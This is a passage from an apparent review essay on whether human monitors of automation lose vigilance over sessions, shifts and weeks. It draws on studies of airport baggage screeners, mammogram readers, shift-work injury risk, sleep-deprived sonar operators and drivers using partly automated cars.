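Planted threats have some weaknesses as a measure of detection. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, cites a study in which a third of the planted images looked unrealistic, so a screener might notice a badly made picture rather than a weapon. She still concluded that the hit rate can be a valid measure of detection at work, based partly on tests in which people tried to smuggle real threats past a checkpoint. She estimated that an airport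 needs about 100 planted threats per screener to measure individuals with acceptable reliability. Airports usually can't calculate a false alarm rate, because the system does not record whether a rejected bag contained something prohibited. Without that rate, researchers can't tell whether a fall in hits comes from lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion.

The feedback may also help keep screeners alert, as it did for Mackworth's observers. Someone monitoring automation who never receives a planted failure might therefore show a larger decline in performance than these screeners do.

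### An hour of baggage screening

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger first tested longer sessions in a laboratory study, published in 2020. As Buser describes it, 71 professional screeners inspected X-ray images for 60 minutes on two occasions, three to five weeks apart. One bag in eight contained a gun, knife or bomb on one occasion, and half did on the other. Some screeners worked for the whole hour, while the rest took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes.

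The usual measure of sensitivity, d', assumes that dangerous and harmless bags vary equally in how suspicious they look. The researchers estimated that harmless bags vary only 0.65 times as much as dangerous ones, so they relied on a related measure that allows for the difference. With d', a screener who had only become less willing to flag bags would seem to have improved, which could hide a real loss of sensitivity. For example, going from 90% hits and 20% false alarms to 77.6% hits and 5% false alarms would raise d' from 2.12 to 2.40 with no change in ability.

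By that measure, the screeners did not get worse. Their sensitivity rose slightly between the first 20 minutes and the second, perhaps because they were getting used to the test. Breaks made no difference to detection, although screeners who worked without them reported more distress. The screeners' criterion did change after the first 20 minutes. False alarms fell when one bag in eight contained a threat and rose when half the bags did. The researchers had told the screeners how common threats would be, but the screeners apparently adjusted fully only after experiencing it.

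At work, screeners encounter threats in far fewer than one bag in eight, and missing a bomb in a laboratory harms nobody. Buser and colleagues therefore ran a four-month study at an international airport. The national aviation authorities allowed it on condition that the researchers monitored detection and stopped at once if security was threatened. Twenty-two screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time, while a control group of 19 worked for about 20 minutes. Both groups inspected images of real cabin baggage from a quiet room near the checkpoint. In the longer sessions, screeners inspected an average of about seven images a minute.

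The two groups detected almost the same share of the planted threats, 85.5% in the longer sessions and 85.7% in the control group. With so few screeners, the study could easily have missed a true difference of four percentage points in either direction. The changes within the longer sessions are more informative. Hit rates fell as the session went on when task load, the number of images inspected per minute, was high, but did not fall significantly when it was low or average. At every level of load, screeners also became faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search.

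Buser and colleagues had reason to look for this pattern, because Meuter and Lacherez had reported something similar in 2016. In the 2016 study, which used sessions of up to 30 minutes, screeners' hit rate held steady when images came slowly, but at more than 5.4 images a minute it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

A much larger study found a small decline even without unusually long sessions. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 images with planted threats that 1,482 screeners at a European airport had inspected over two years. The same people worked sometimes at the checkpoint and sometimes in a quieter remote room. Their hit rate, the share of threats they detected, was about 1.1 percentage points higher in the remote room. But it fell as a session went on in both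 places, and there was no sign that it fell less in the remote room. The fall was again steeper at high load.

Both teams published statistical models that can be used to calculate a typical screener's expected hit rate. In the table, "early" and "late" mean one standard deviation before and after the average time on task, and "low" and "high" load mean one standard deviation below and above the average load. The figures from Latscha and colleagues are for work at the checkpoint.

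| Study and task load | Early (calculated) | Late (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Buser and colleagues, low load | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| Buser and colleagues, average load | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Buser and colleagues, high load | 86.9% | 81.4% |
| Latscha and colleagues, low load | 87.3% | 87.0% |
| Latscha and colleagues, average load | 87.2% | 86.6% |
| Latscha and colleagues, high load | 87.1% | 86.3% |

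The two studies agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. Buser and colleagues report no significant fall at average load, but their best estimate is a fall of nearly two points, and their confidence interval allows for a fall of about three and a half. The longer sessions in Buser's study probably explain part of the difference in the size of the fall, since Latscha and colleagues excluded sessions of more than 25 minutes. Latscha and colleagues also had to average load over a whole day, which combines busy and quiet spells and may understate the effect of a rush.

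It is less clear that high load caused the steeper decline. Both teams measured load by how many images the screener got through, which depends on the screener as well as the queue. A screener who hurries will record a higher load and may also miss more threats. To settle the question, researchers would need to control how fast the images arrive.

Screeners in the field study could also stop whenever they felt tired or unable to concentrate. They gave a reason for ending 436 sessions early, and in 129 of these they had chosen to stop. The people still inspecting images after 50 minutes were therefore mostly those who felt able to continue. Fifteen of the screeners later said the work became difficult after about 39 minutes on average, and that about 32 minutes would be ideal. Buser and colleagues suggest that, once the results are confirmed elsewhere, airports consider sessions of 30 to 40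 minutes. Their evidence supports this for screeners who can stop when they need to, but compulsory 40-minute sessions during the morning rush could turn out worse.

### Four hours of baggage screening

Ghylin, Drury and colleagues (2007), in *Temporal effects in a security inspection task*, had certified screeners inspect X-ray images for four hours or 1,000 images. Hits and false alarms were both lower in the fourth hour than in the first. Sensitivity stayed the same, so the researchers concluded that the screeners had adopted a stricter criterion. After the first hour, screeners also decided faster and spent less of their time actively searching each image.

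The shorter search makes the conclusion about the criterion less certain, because an unsearched part of a bag, like a lapse of attention, produces neither hits nor false alarms. Whichever explanation is right, the screener lets more threats through despite steady sensitivity.

The study doesn't necessarily conflict with the 60-minute experiment, in which false alarms also fell when threats were less common. Buser points out that Ghylin and colleagues compared whole hours, so their results can't show what happened within the first one. The results don't support a 20-minute limit in particular, but they suggest that a screener who can work safely for an hour may not be able to do so for four hours.

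### A million mammograms

In England, two experts separately examine each woman's mammograms for signs of cancer and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They normally go through a batch of 30 to 50 women in the same order. If both get worse towards the end, they will both read the same women's mammograms less accurately. In *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014) planned a trial of a remedy in which the second expert would read the batch in reverse order.

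Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2016) had a computer randomly assign batches of mammograms to two groups. In the control group, both experts read a batch in the same direction, either forwards or backwards. In the other group, they read it in opposite directions. Because both groups included backwards reading, an expert reading backwards couldn't tell which group the batch belonged to. Nearly 1.2 million women took part, and the number of cancers detected did not differ significantly between the groups.

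That result did not show what happens in longer sessions, because half of the batches covered 35 women or fewer, and many experts read several batches in a row. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) therefore joined successive batches into sessions, which ended when an expert had entered no decision for at least 20 minutes. They analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women, read by 360 experts, and followed performance up to the 200th woman in a session. At the median speed of 36 seconds per woman, that is about two hours of work.

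Experts recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session, 3.99% at the 40th woman, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th. Nearly all the recalls they avoided would have been false alarms. Average reading time fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. Neither their cancer detection rate nor their sensitivity, the share of all cancers that they found, changed significantly. That total included cancers that came to light through symptoms within three years.

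The two experts in the trial read many of the batches in opposite orders, and recall rates fell during a batch for both of them. This suggests that the fall was not due to differences between the women at the beginning and end of a batch. If women with suspicious mammograms had tended to come early for one expert, they would have come late for the other, and recalls should have fallen for the first expert and risen for the second.

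The researchers dealt with several other sources of bias as well:

- Fast experts who seldom recalled anyone might have chosen longer sessions, which would have lowered the average recall rate late on. The researchers compared sessions of at least a given length and found the same fall each time.
- Experts might have put difficult cases aside for later. The software recorded when they did so, and the researchers left those cases out of the main analysis.
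- At most centres, the second expert could see the first one's decision. The main analysis used only the first expert's.

These checks make it very likely that experts really do recall fewer women as a session goes on. They can't show what would happen if experts had no choice about when to stop, because those who felt tired could take a break, and experts chose when to end even the long sessions.

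The evidence that cancer detection holds steady is also weaker than it first appears. The researchers estimated that the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five women examined, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, that compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. Chance could explain all of the estimated fall, but the study can't rule out a loss large enough to matter to the women examined.

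A Norwegian study of 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists did find a small loss (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021, *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*). Between the 10th and the 150th woman in a session, estimated sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 85.9%. The false positive rate also fell, from 5.4% to 4.3%, and the median reading time fell from 35 seconds to 23. By the 200th woman, the rate of correctly detected cancers had fallen from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 readings, a drop of about a tenth, which is close to the English estimate.

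We can't tell from the Norwegian figures how much of this was due to missed cancers. Between the 10th and 150th woman, correct detections fell by 0.3 per 1,000 readings, but recorded misses rose by only 0.06. The rest of the fall may have occurred because fewer of the later women had cancer. Norwegian radiologists sometimes heard about suspicious cases in advance and read them first, although the researchers tried to reduce this effect by leaving the first three positions out of their model. Or both radiologists may have missed more cancers late in the batch. The study counted a miss only if the other radiologist caught the cancer, so it didn't count cancers that both missed. The English researchers largely avoided this problem by following women for three years.

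Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that a stricter criterion did little harm in England because experts there were recalling women on slight evidence. If so, becoming stricter would mainly spare healthy women a recall. This explanation fits Norway less well, because radiologists there flagged a larger share of women and still seem to have lost some detections. The comparison is rough, since a flag in Norway led to a discussion rather than directly to a recall.

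Long sessions may reduce accuracy more in some image-reading tasks than in mammography. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* found that people learning to read a shortened form of breast MRI tended to raise fewer false alarms in longer batches but also to detect fewer cancers. Their overall accuracy tended to worsen in batches of more than 50 scans. Each scan includes more images than a mammogram, so 50 scans may be more tiring to read than 50 mammograms.

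### Why professionals decline so little

Experience is probably not the main explanation. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, radiologists who routinely read mammograms found 85% of the cancers in a test set, compared with 84% for those who did not. The routine readers correctly cleared 66% of the healthy women, compared with 56% for the others. The experienced readers thus raised fewer false alarms, but the comparison doesn't show whether experience prevents decline over a long session. Cymek's participants, who had no such experience, searched imitation mammograms for about an hour, and the number of targets they found did not reliably fall.

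Control over the pace of work explains more. An expert can look at a difficult mammogram for longer, and an American screener can stop the conveyor belt or run it backwards. A brief lapse then delays the work instead of causing a miss. Speed and colleagues mention a four-hour test in which inspectors used electric currents to look for defects at their own pace, and detection did not change. They also mention inspectors who searched for weeds from an aircraft and got worse over several hours, presumably because they couldn't pause for a second look.

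The steeper decline at high load fits this explanation too, because a screener with a queue of bags has less freedom to slow down. But none of these studies compared the same professionals reading the same images at a fixed pace and at their own pace, which would test it directly. If pace is the main reason, we can infer little from the mammography results about an operator whose automation acts after five seconds whether or not anyone has checked it.

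Short pauses may help in a similar way. A 1985 review by Craig, cited by Speed and colleagues, found that inspectors on long jobs often inspect for only 5 to 15 minutes at a time. Checkpoint screeners have to order bag searches, ask colleagues for advice and wait for passengers to collect their belongings. In the English study, an expert could stop for 19 minutes without starting a new session. The pattern was the same when the researchers counted ten minutes as a break, though many shorter pauses would still have counted as work. A quiet period at a checkpoint provides both pauses and a slower pace, and nobody has separated the benefits of the two.

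A changing criterion explains why hits and false alarms often fall together, but the reason for the change is disputed. Buser and colleagues favour a theory that Rubinstein proposed in 2020, in which inspectors unconsciously save effort by searching faster and reporting fewer targets. This fits the airport results better than the older theories do. Screeners did not decline most when they had few images to inspect, as they should have if boredom were the problem. They also sped up over time, whereas one would expect them to slow down if they had run out of mental resources. Latscha and colleagues found that screeners spent less and less time on the images in which they missed a threat, while the time they took to find one hardly changed. They may have been giving up sooner when they saw nothing suspicious.

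False alarms rose in the laboratory when half the bags contained threats. Saving effort doesn't easily explain that rise, but adjustment to recent experience does, because those screeners kept finding threats. After many harmless images in a row, the same tendency would make people less willing to report a threat and could also make them stop searching sooner. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose a model of this kind for mammography.

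Even experts who read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year seem to do something like relearning each morning how rare cancer is. They recalled about 5% of women when they started after at least eight hours away from reading, and 4.7% when the analysis also included sessions that followed shorter breaks. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, had already found a higher recall rate in the first ten cases after a break of more than an hour than in the next ten. Perhaps recent cases influence people more than their long experience does, and a break weakens that influence. If so, a break would make inspectors readier to report something without making them better at recognising it. That would help where people miss things because they have become more reluctant to report them, but in English mammography it seems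 mostly to have produced more false alarms.

Selection could also make professionals look more resistant than they are. Airports can act when a screener's hit rate is low, and people who find the work unbearable may leave. Those who remain may always have been good at sustaining attention, in which case training other people wouldn't produce the same result. In the four-month study, differences between screeners accounted for about five times as much of the variation in hits as time on task, load, time of day and the date combined. But a screener with a lower hit rate doesn't necessarily decline faster during a session. To test whether selection matters, researchers would have to measure how much new recruits decline within a session and see whether those who decline most are the ones who leave.

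## What can an hour in the laboratory say about a whole shift?

In the simulated chemical plant, people worked for 48 minutes, a tenth of an eight-hour shift. Over that time, those who worked alone checked slightly more often, and those who thought they shared the task checked slightly less often. Nobody was observed for longer, so these trends may not continue through a whole shift.

An hour is long enough to show some effects. By randomly assigning people to work alone or with a partner, researchers can show that sharing the work reduces checking during that hour. A short session also captures most of the decline in classic vigilance tasks, because it comes in the first half hour. But performance doesn't always decline this early when people supervise automation. The students who supervised four simulated aircraft for two hours judged the tanks fairly steadily for 45 minutes and then got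 worse for an hour, so a 48-minute experiment would have ended just as the decline began.

### Three shifts that begin alike

Suppose an operator starts by checking 9 of the 12 chambers per four-minute block, and the number rises by 0.05 with every block. After 48 minutes, the operator checks 9.6 chambers per block. At that rate, the operator reaches all 12 after 60 blocks, or four hours. By the end of an eight-hour shift, the same rate would give 15 checks on 12 chambers, so the trend can't continue for the whole shift even if it describes the first hour well.

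At least two other curves describe that hour about equally well. In one, practice brings smaller and smaller gains, and checking levels off at 10 chambers. In the other, fatigue slowly overtakes the gains from practice. If k is the number of blocks since the start, the three invented curves are:

Straight line: 9 + 0.05k

Levelling off: 10 − e^(−k/13)

Rise and fall: 9 + 0.056k − 0.0005k²

| Time since the start | Straight line | Levelling off | Rise and fall |
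|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 24 minutes | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| 48 minutes | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 2 hours | 10.5 | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| 4 hours | 12.0 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| 8 hours | 15.0 (impossible) | 10.0 | 8.5 |

During the first 48 minutes, the curves never differ by more than about 0.07 checks per block. If 18 people each check about 78% of the chambers, their average for one block has a standard error of about a third of a check from chance alone, roughly five times that difference. Pooling all 12 blocks wouldn't be enough to tell the curves apart, because they all bend only slightly and differ only in how much.

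Even a total for the whole shift could hide a late decline in checking. Over eight hours, the operator who levels off averages 9.9 checks per block, and the one who rises and falls averages 10.0. But in the last block, the second operator makes 1.5 fewer checks than the first operator, and fewer than at the start of the day. Researchers would need counts from each part of the shift to see this.

### What short experiments leave out

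Participants usually arrive rested and during the day, so they probably perform better than people on a real shift. A single session also can't reproduce tiredness that builds up over several shifts. Folkard and Lombardi (2006), in *Modeling the Impact of the Components of Long Work Hours on Injuries*, pooled published records of injuries and accidents, mostly from industry. The risk was about 15% higher on afternoon shifts than on morning shifts, and 28% higher on night shifts. It was also 36% higher on the fourth night shift in a row than on the first, and 17% higher on the fourth day shift in a row than on the first, although the studies agreed less about day shifts.

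Laboratory sessions also leave out meals and breaks, which makes people look worse than they would on a real shift. Mackworth's observers recovered after half an hour's rest, and an operator who eats lunch halfway through a shift may recover too. The effect of a handover is harder to predict, because the new operator is fresher but doesn't yet know what the system has been doing.

Experience could help or harm monitoring over a shift. Part of the rise in checking among novices may come from learning the job, and an operator who learned it years ago can't improve in the same way. That operator may have a quick, reliable routine that survives tiredness, or may have largely stopped checking long before the shift began.

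Automation failures in the laboratory rarely hurt anyone, so participants have less reason than pilots to keep watching, and their vigilance may decline more steeply than it would at work. Frequent planted failures can have the opposite effect, because they keep participants suspicious and so help them detect more failures than they would on a real shift.

Finally, participants know that somebody is observing them. Robohub reports that the Berlin researchers who studied circuit-board inspection consider social loafing hard to simulate for this reason. An observer probably makes people check more, at least at first. If this effect wears off after a few hours, people could check less later in a shift even if they aren't tired.

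Some of these biases make the problem look too small in short experiments and others make it look too large. Nobody knows their sizes well enough to estimate their net effect, so researchers disagree about its direction. Linda Onnasch, the senior researcher on the circuit-board experiment, told Robohub that in longer, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback, "the loss of motivation tends to be much greater". This is a reasonable conjecture, but her experiment can't support it because it lasted about 90 minutes.

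Mackie argued in 1987 that monitoring jobs often include breaks that may limit the decline in vigilance. Hancock blames the laboratory tasks themselves, arguing that their displays bore people and take away their control over what they do. A real workplace need not have either fault. Joel Warm and his colleagues disagreed because they thought automation makes a decline more likely, however well the display is designed.

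The evidence from professionals fits Mackie's view better than Onnasch's, since the performance of airport screeners and mammogram readers declines only slightly. But it doesn't refute Onnasch, who was talking about jobs with little feedback. Screeners get immediate feedback on planted threats, and both groups have considerable control over their pace. An operator in a job with little feedback could have regular breaks and still lose motivation.

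One way to judge how far laboratory findings apply elsewhere is to compare the tasks. In *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016) listed 18 features of classic vigilance tasks, such as rare signals, frequent non-signals and a person working in isolation, and looked for them in 69 tasks from 39 publications on driver vigilance. Where noticing and responding were part of normal driving, the tasks had on average 36% of the features. Where researchers had added a separate detection task, the average was 64%. Cabrall and his colleagues concluded that the well-known decline in vigilance has little overlap with what driving researchers study.

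The 36% exaggerates the difference, because researchers didn't report whether another 46% of the features were present. Only about 18% clearly differed from the classic task. Of the features researchers described, roughly two-thirds matched in the normal driving tasks and three-quarters in the added ones. The stronger finding is that researchers reported very little about the conditions. They gave the signal rate for only 21% of the normal driving tasks, although event and signal rates strongly affect vigilance.

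Simulated driving tasks also differed from those on the road. Other traffic was present in 91% of the on-road tasks but only 48% of the simulated ones. Drivers had to hold a fixed speed or lane position in 36% of the on-road tasks and 74% of the simulated ones. An empty simulated road at constant speed is probably duller than most journeys, which supports Hancock, though a long motorway drive at night may be about as dull.

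### Accidents and errors by the hour

Accident records cover the hours of a shift that laboratory experiments do not. Folkard and Lombardi combined four sets of data on risk by time on duty. Two were German, covering more than 1.2 million injuries and more than 2,000 deaths respectively. The third covered 160,000 Swedish injuries, and the fourth combined smaller studies of accidents and of trains passing stop signals. The original researchers had tried to correct for fewer people being at work in the ninth hour than in the first.

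Risk was slightly raised from the second hour to the fifth, then dipped, but otherwise rose at an increasing rate over the shift. Someone who followed workers for only six hours could have concluded that the highest risk had passed. Average risk was similar for shifts of between four and nine hours. Compared with an eight-hour shift, it was 13.0% higher for a ten-hour shift and 27.5% higher for a twelve-hour one.

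These averages understate the risk in the last hours. If the average risk per hour is 1 over eight hours, the total is 8. An average of 1.13 over ten hours totals 11.3, so the ninth and tenth hours must average 1.65. An average of 1.275 over twelve hours totals 15.3, so the eleventh and twelfth must average 2.0. By this estimate, a worker is about twice as likely to have an accident in each of the last two hours of a twelve-hour shift as in an average hour of the first eight.

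A later survey of more than 12,000 men gives some support for the estimates. Compared with days of eight to just under ten hours, days of ten to just under twelve had 12% more injuries or illnesses (the pooled data implied 13%), and days of twelve to just under fourteen had 29% more (the pooled data implied 28%). People who work such long days may differ from others in their jobs or health, so the agreement doesn't prove that the longer hours caused the increase.

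The early hump in risk looks like a conflict between attention and routine. Folkard and Lombardi suggest that people put in less deliberate effort after the first hour, before automatic processing has made up for it. A rest in the middle of the shift could also explain why risk falls after the fifth hour, but similar humps appear where people get breaks about every two hours. If Folkard and Lombardi are right, routine could protect people only later in the shift. This can't be tested with injury counts, because they don't record how people were paying attention.

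Breaks also affect the risk of injury. Tucker and his colleagues studied an engineering plant where people had a break after every two hours of work. Injuries were about twice as common in the last half hour before a break as in the first half hour after one. The pattern was much the same on day and night shifts, and in each of the three two-hour periods they compared. Part of the risk seems to build up over two hours and fall after a rest, while another part grows over the day. The review *Shift work, safety and productivity* (2003) notes that a long night shift with frequent breaks might be safer than a shorter one.

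These figures count injuries, not failures to notice that automation has gone wrong. Someone watching a machine attentively can still be injured by a clumsy movement, and a failure that goes unnoticed may injure nobody. The figures also depend on who reports the injuries. At one engineering company, injured people went to a nurse during the day, but at night the clinic was closed and security guards gave first aid at the gate. The company recorded substantially fewer injuries at night, and even the daytime number varied with the nurse on duty.

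Air traffic control seems to show the opposite pattern. Controllers make an operational error when they let aircraft get closer together than the rules allow. *En Route Operational Errors*, a report on US controllers, cites a review by Schroeder, Bailey, Manning and Pounds of the literature from 1960 to 2004. They found that a relatively high percentage of errors occurred in the first ten minutes after a controller took over a section of airspace, across different types of facility.

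A high share of errors early in a spell on position doesn't necessarily mean a high risk, because every spell has a first ten minutes and many end before the ninetieth. Suppose 100 controllers work the first half hour of a spell, 60 work the second, 30 work the third and none work longer. If the risk never changes, 100 of every 190 errors, or 53%, will fall in the first half hour. In one set of US records, the figure was nearly 50%. New arrivals may still be at higher risk because they haven't yet grasped the traffic, which would fit Bainbridge's remark about operators who come in early to get a feel for the process.

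This could also explain why better handover briefings failed to change the pattern, and why the official forms listed the briefing as a cause of only a small percentage of errors. To find out whether risk is higher early on, researchers need to divide the errors in each period by the time controllers spent working in it, and allow for how busy they were. Bailey (2012), in *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, adds that error rates do not directly measure risk to safety. Controllers also direct traffic themselves, so even a correct curve would describe active work better than supervising automation.

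### Operators who have been awake all night

One experiment comes closer to the question because trained military staff worked with fallible automation while short of sleep. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 36 people who had trained to find threats on sonar images of the sea floor. The participants completed four sessions, at 7 in the morning, 6 in the evening, half past midnight and 7 the next morning, without sleeping in between. In three of the sessions, an automatic aid circled possible targets, and the operator accepted or rejected each one. The aid circled some harmless objects and missed some real targets, as the navy's own systems do.

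The operators became very sleepy, rising from about 4 to 8 on a nine-point scale. Yet with the aid they found 79% of the main targets when fresh, 80.5% after midnight and 78.3% the next morning. They also worked faster, taking 103 minutes when fresh and 73 in the final session. The shares of good and bad advice they accepted did not clearly change.

Smith and colleagues think that expertise and learning, rather than the aid, kept performance up. Operators found as many targets without the aid when fresh, and nobody worked without it at night, so the experiment can't show that it protected tired people. The session times support their explanation. Operators who did their unaided session first took 105 minutes over it, while those who had already done one session with the aid took 73, and both groups were alert. Practice therefore probably explains much of the later speeding up, and it may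 have hidden some harm from fatigue.

The measured hit rate stayed steady, but a true fall of eight or ten percentage points could have gone unnoticed because scores varied so much between people. Each set of images contained only five main targets, so one miss lowered a person's score by 20 points. The hit rate also combines targets that the aid had circled with those it had missed. A tired operator could keep confirming the circled targets correctly while finding fewer of those the aid had missed, where human monitoring matters most.

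Other measures did get worse. Trust in the aid fell from 3.40 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale, although the aid's behaviour never changed. Operators also became more confident in their false alarms, which matters because the navy uses their confidence to decide what to send to investigate. The experiment is good evidence that trained people can still search well after a sleepless night if they set their own pace. But they had hours away from the task between sessions, so the results don't show what happens in the seventh hour of a continuous watch.

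Bosch and colleagues compared their train simulator with a real railway. Six other drivers followed the same routine, two short drives with an hour-long memory task in between, on a line in Saxony that was closed to other trains. Their sleepiness rose from 2.2 to 3.3, about half as much as in the simulator. In both places, heart-rate variability rose and breathing slowed, as they tend to when people become less alert, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

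Drivers in the simulator were sleepier than those on real trains in Saxony, but any of several differences could explain this. The simulator regulated the train's speed, while the drivers in Saxony controlled it themselves and also had to deal with level crossings. The Saxony drivers were also a different group, with an average age of 52 rather than 38, and were less sleepy at the start. Reaction times on the real line fell from 11.7 seconds to 3.5, but only three drivers supplied usable data. Neither group supervised anything for longer than 15 minutes at a time, so the study provides very little evidence about a whole shift.

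### Why one failure per person is not enough

A realistic experiment should have very few failures, but then each person provides very little information. Suppose that people catch 80% of failures early in a shift and 60% late, and that each person encounters only one. Different people must then supply the early and late results. The number needed at each time point is:

n = (1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

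Here p₁ is 0.8, p₂ is 0.6 and p is their average, 0.7. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The numerator is about 3.25 and the denominator is 0.04, so the study needs 82 people at each time point.

Two time points therefore require 164 people. Telling a steady fall from a rise followed by a fall takes at least three time points, which require 246. With 18 people at each of two time points, the study would detect the difference about one time in four. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, which would still matter in a power station, requires 294 people at each point. The need for so many people, each working a full shift to meet one failure, helps explain why researchers prefer hour-long sessions with several failures.

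### A study that could answer the question

Earlier studies have separately included most of the features that a decisive study would need. The chemical plant experiment logged every check, the airport study tested professionals with planted threats, and the undersea study used experts who were actually tired. A decisive study would combine these features over full shifts, with trained operators supervising a system they know.

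A study of whole shifts should plant failures at unpredictable times. If every shift contained exactly one, operators could relax after finding it. To avoid this, a computer could give each hour a one-in-eight chance of a failure. An eight-hour shift would then contain one failure on average, but about a third of shifts would have none. At the pace of the simulated chemical plant, that averages one failure per 1,440 chambers.

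The researchers would need about 656 shifts to collect 82 failures in the first hour and 82 in the last. Forty operators could cover these in 17 shifts each, roughly a month of work. Detecting a fall of only ten points would take about 59 shifts per operator. People may also decline at different rates, which would increase the number of operators needed.

A month of planted failures might make the operators more suspicious, as Bainbridge warned. The researchers could test for this by comparing how each operator responds to the first few failures and to later ones. They would need to match early and late failures for difficulty, which the experiments with a fixed order of images could not do. But a month also gives people time to get used to being observed.

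The logs should record which readings each operator opened and for how long, so that the researchers can tell whether an operator skipped a check or looked at a reading without taking it in. They should also record performance on the other tasks, so that the researchers can tell whether operators monitor less closely because they are tired or because they trust the automation.

Staggered shifts could separate time on task from time of day. If one group starts at 6 in the morning and another at 1 in the afternoon, the first is in its eighth hour while the second is in its first. The groups should swap each week, because people who start at 6 often sleep less. The early group would still have been awake for longer, so the researchers would also have to record sleep. They should also randomize the timing of breaks, so that operators don't rest whenever they feel tired.

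A simulator would be the safest place to start, but an operator there knows that no real accident can happen. In a working plant, the researchers could insert a wrong diagnosis into the automation's report and use software to reveal the test before the operator's response reaches any equipment. They would also need a way to withdraw the test at once if a real fault occurred.

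## What changes over weeks and months of supervising the same system?

A night's sleep removes most of the tiredness of a shift, but people keep what they have learned about the system. An operator who finds no errors all week starts the next week with more trust and perhaps a few new habits. Learned carelessness can build up this way over many sessions that are each too short to tire anyone. Recovery isn't always complete, since the risk of injury rises over successive night shifts. But if someone who sleeps normally and uses a system for 15 minutes a day checks it less in the fourth week, fatigue is unlikely to be the reason.

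Skills can also fade over months, as Bainbridge warned. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before AI-assisted detection was introduced, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, and Gan and Gan point out that the doctors' effort or the mix of patients could also have changed.

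### A month with a car that steers itself

The best field evidence on repeated supervision comes from drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran studies that filmed people using partly automated cars for a month. In the first, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90. Its Pilot Assist system steers within the lane and keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver is supposed to watch the road and hold the wheel. The longer people used it, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone.

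In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed this group again together with two later ones, 29 drivers in all. Each driver had about 90 minutes of training and then used the car as if it were their own. Analysts watched the video and noted whenever a driver used a phone or the car's controls, ate, groomed or reached for something. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on these activities on motorways and similar roads.

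| Drivers | Unassisted, weeks 1–2 | Unassisted, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 people) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Group B (10 people) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 people) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but later they were more distracted. The increase in distraction with Pilot Assist was statistically significant in group B. It just missed significance in group A, but the share of time that group had both hands off the wheel rose significantly, from 0.5% to 6.2%. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning and hardly changed.

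An ordinary vigilance decrement can't explain these increases, because the average trip included only 13 minutes on the relevant roads and drivers had days to recover between the first fortnight and the last.

These increases are based on very little driving, though. In the last two weeks, the ten people in group B used Pilot Assist for a total of about 36 minutes. They were distracted for 24.7% of that time, or about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on eating, grooming and similar activities. A few long meals could account for much of this distraction.

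People also used the automation less in the second half of the month. If the cautious drivers stopped using it, most of the remaining minutes would have come from bolder drivers, and the average would have risen even if nobody's behaviour had changed. Reagan and colleagues think something like this probably exaggerated the change in the first study.

Group C may have gone through the same change faster. Its members averaged two hours with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight, compared with about 10 minutes in group A and 14 in group B. If 10 to 14 minutes of use is enough to make people relax, group C would have relaxed within the first few days, too early for a comparison of fortnights to detect. But group C also differed in other ways. The researchers had recruited its members for their weekly motorway mileage and emphasised the automation's benefits in their training, and Volvo had twice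 updated the software by then.

Another study had a different result. According to Reagan and colleagues, McDonnell and her co-authors measured drivers' mental workload on fixed routes before and after six weeks of using partly automated cars. At first the workload was about the same with and without the automation. After six weeks it was higher with the automation, although on the simpler motorway it had fallen since the first drive. Those drivers may still have been supervising carefully, but they may also have behaved better on a test drive than on the way to work.

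These findings don't show how many hazards the Volvo drivers would have missed. A driver who is eating can still look up in time, and the automation may prevent some crashes that distraction would otherwise cause. Reagan and colleagues say it is still unclear whether drivers are safer with partial automation than without it.

### Learning to satisfy the reminder

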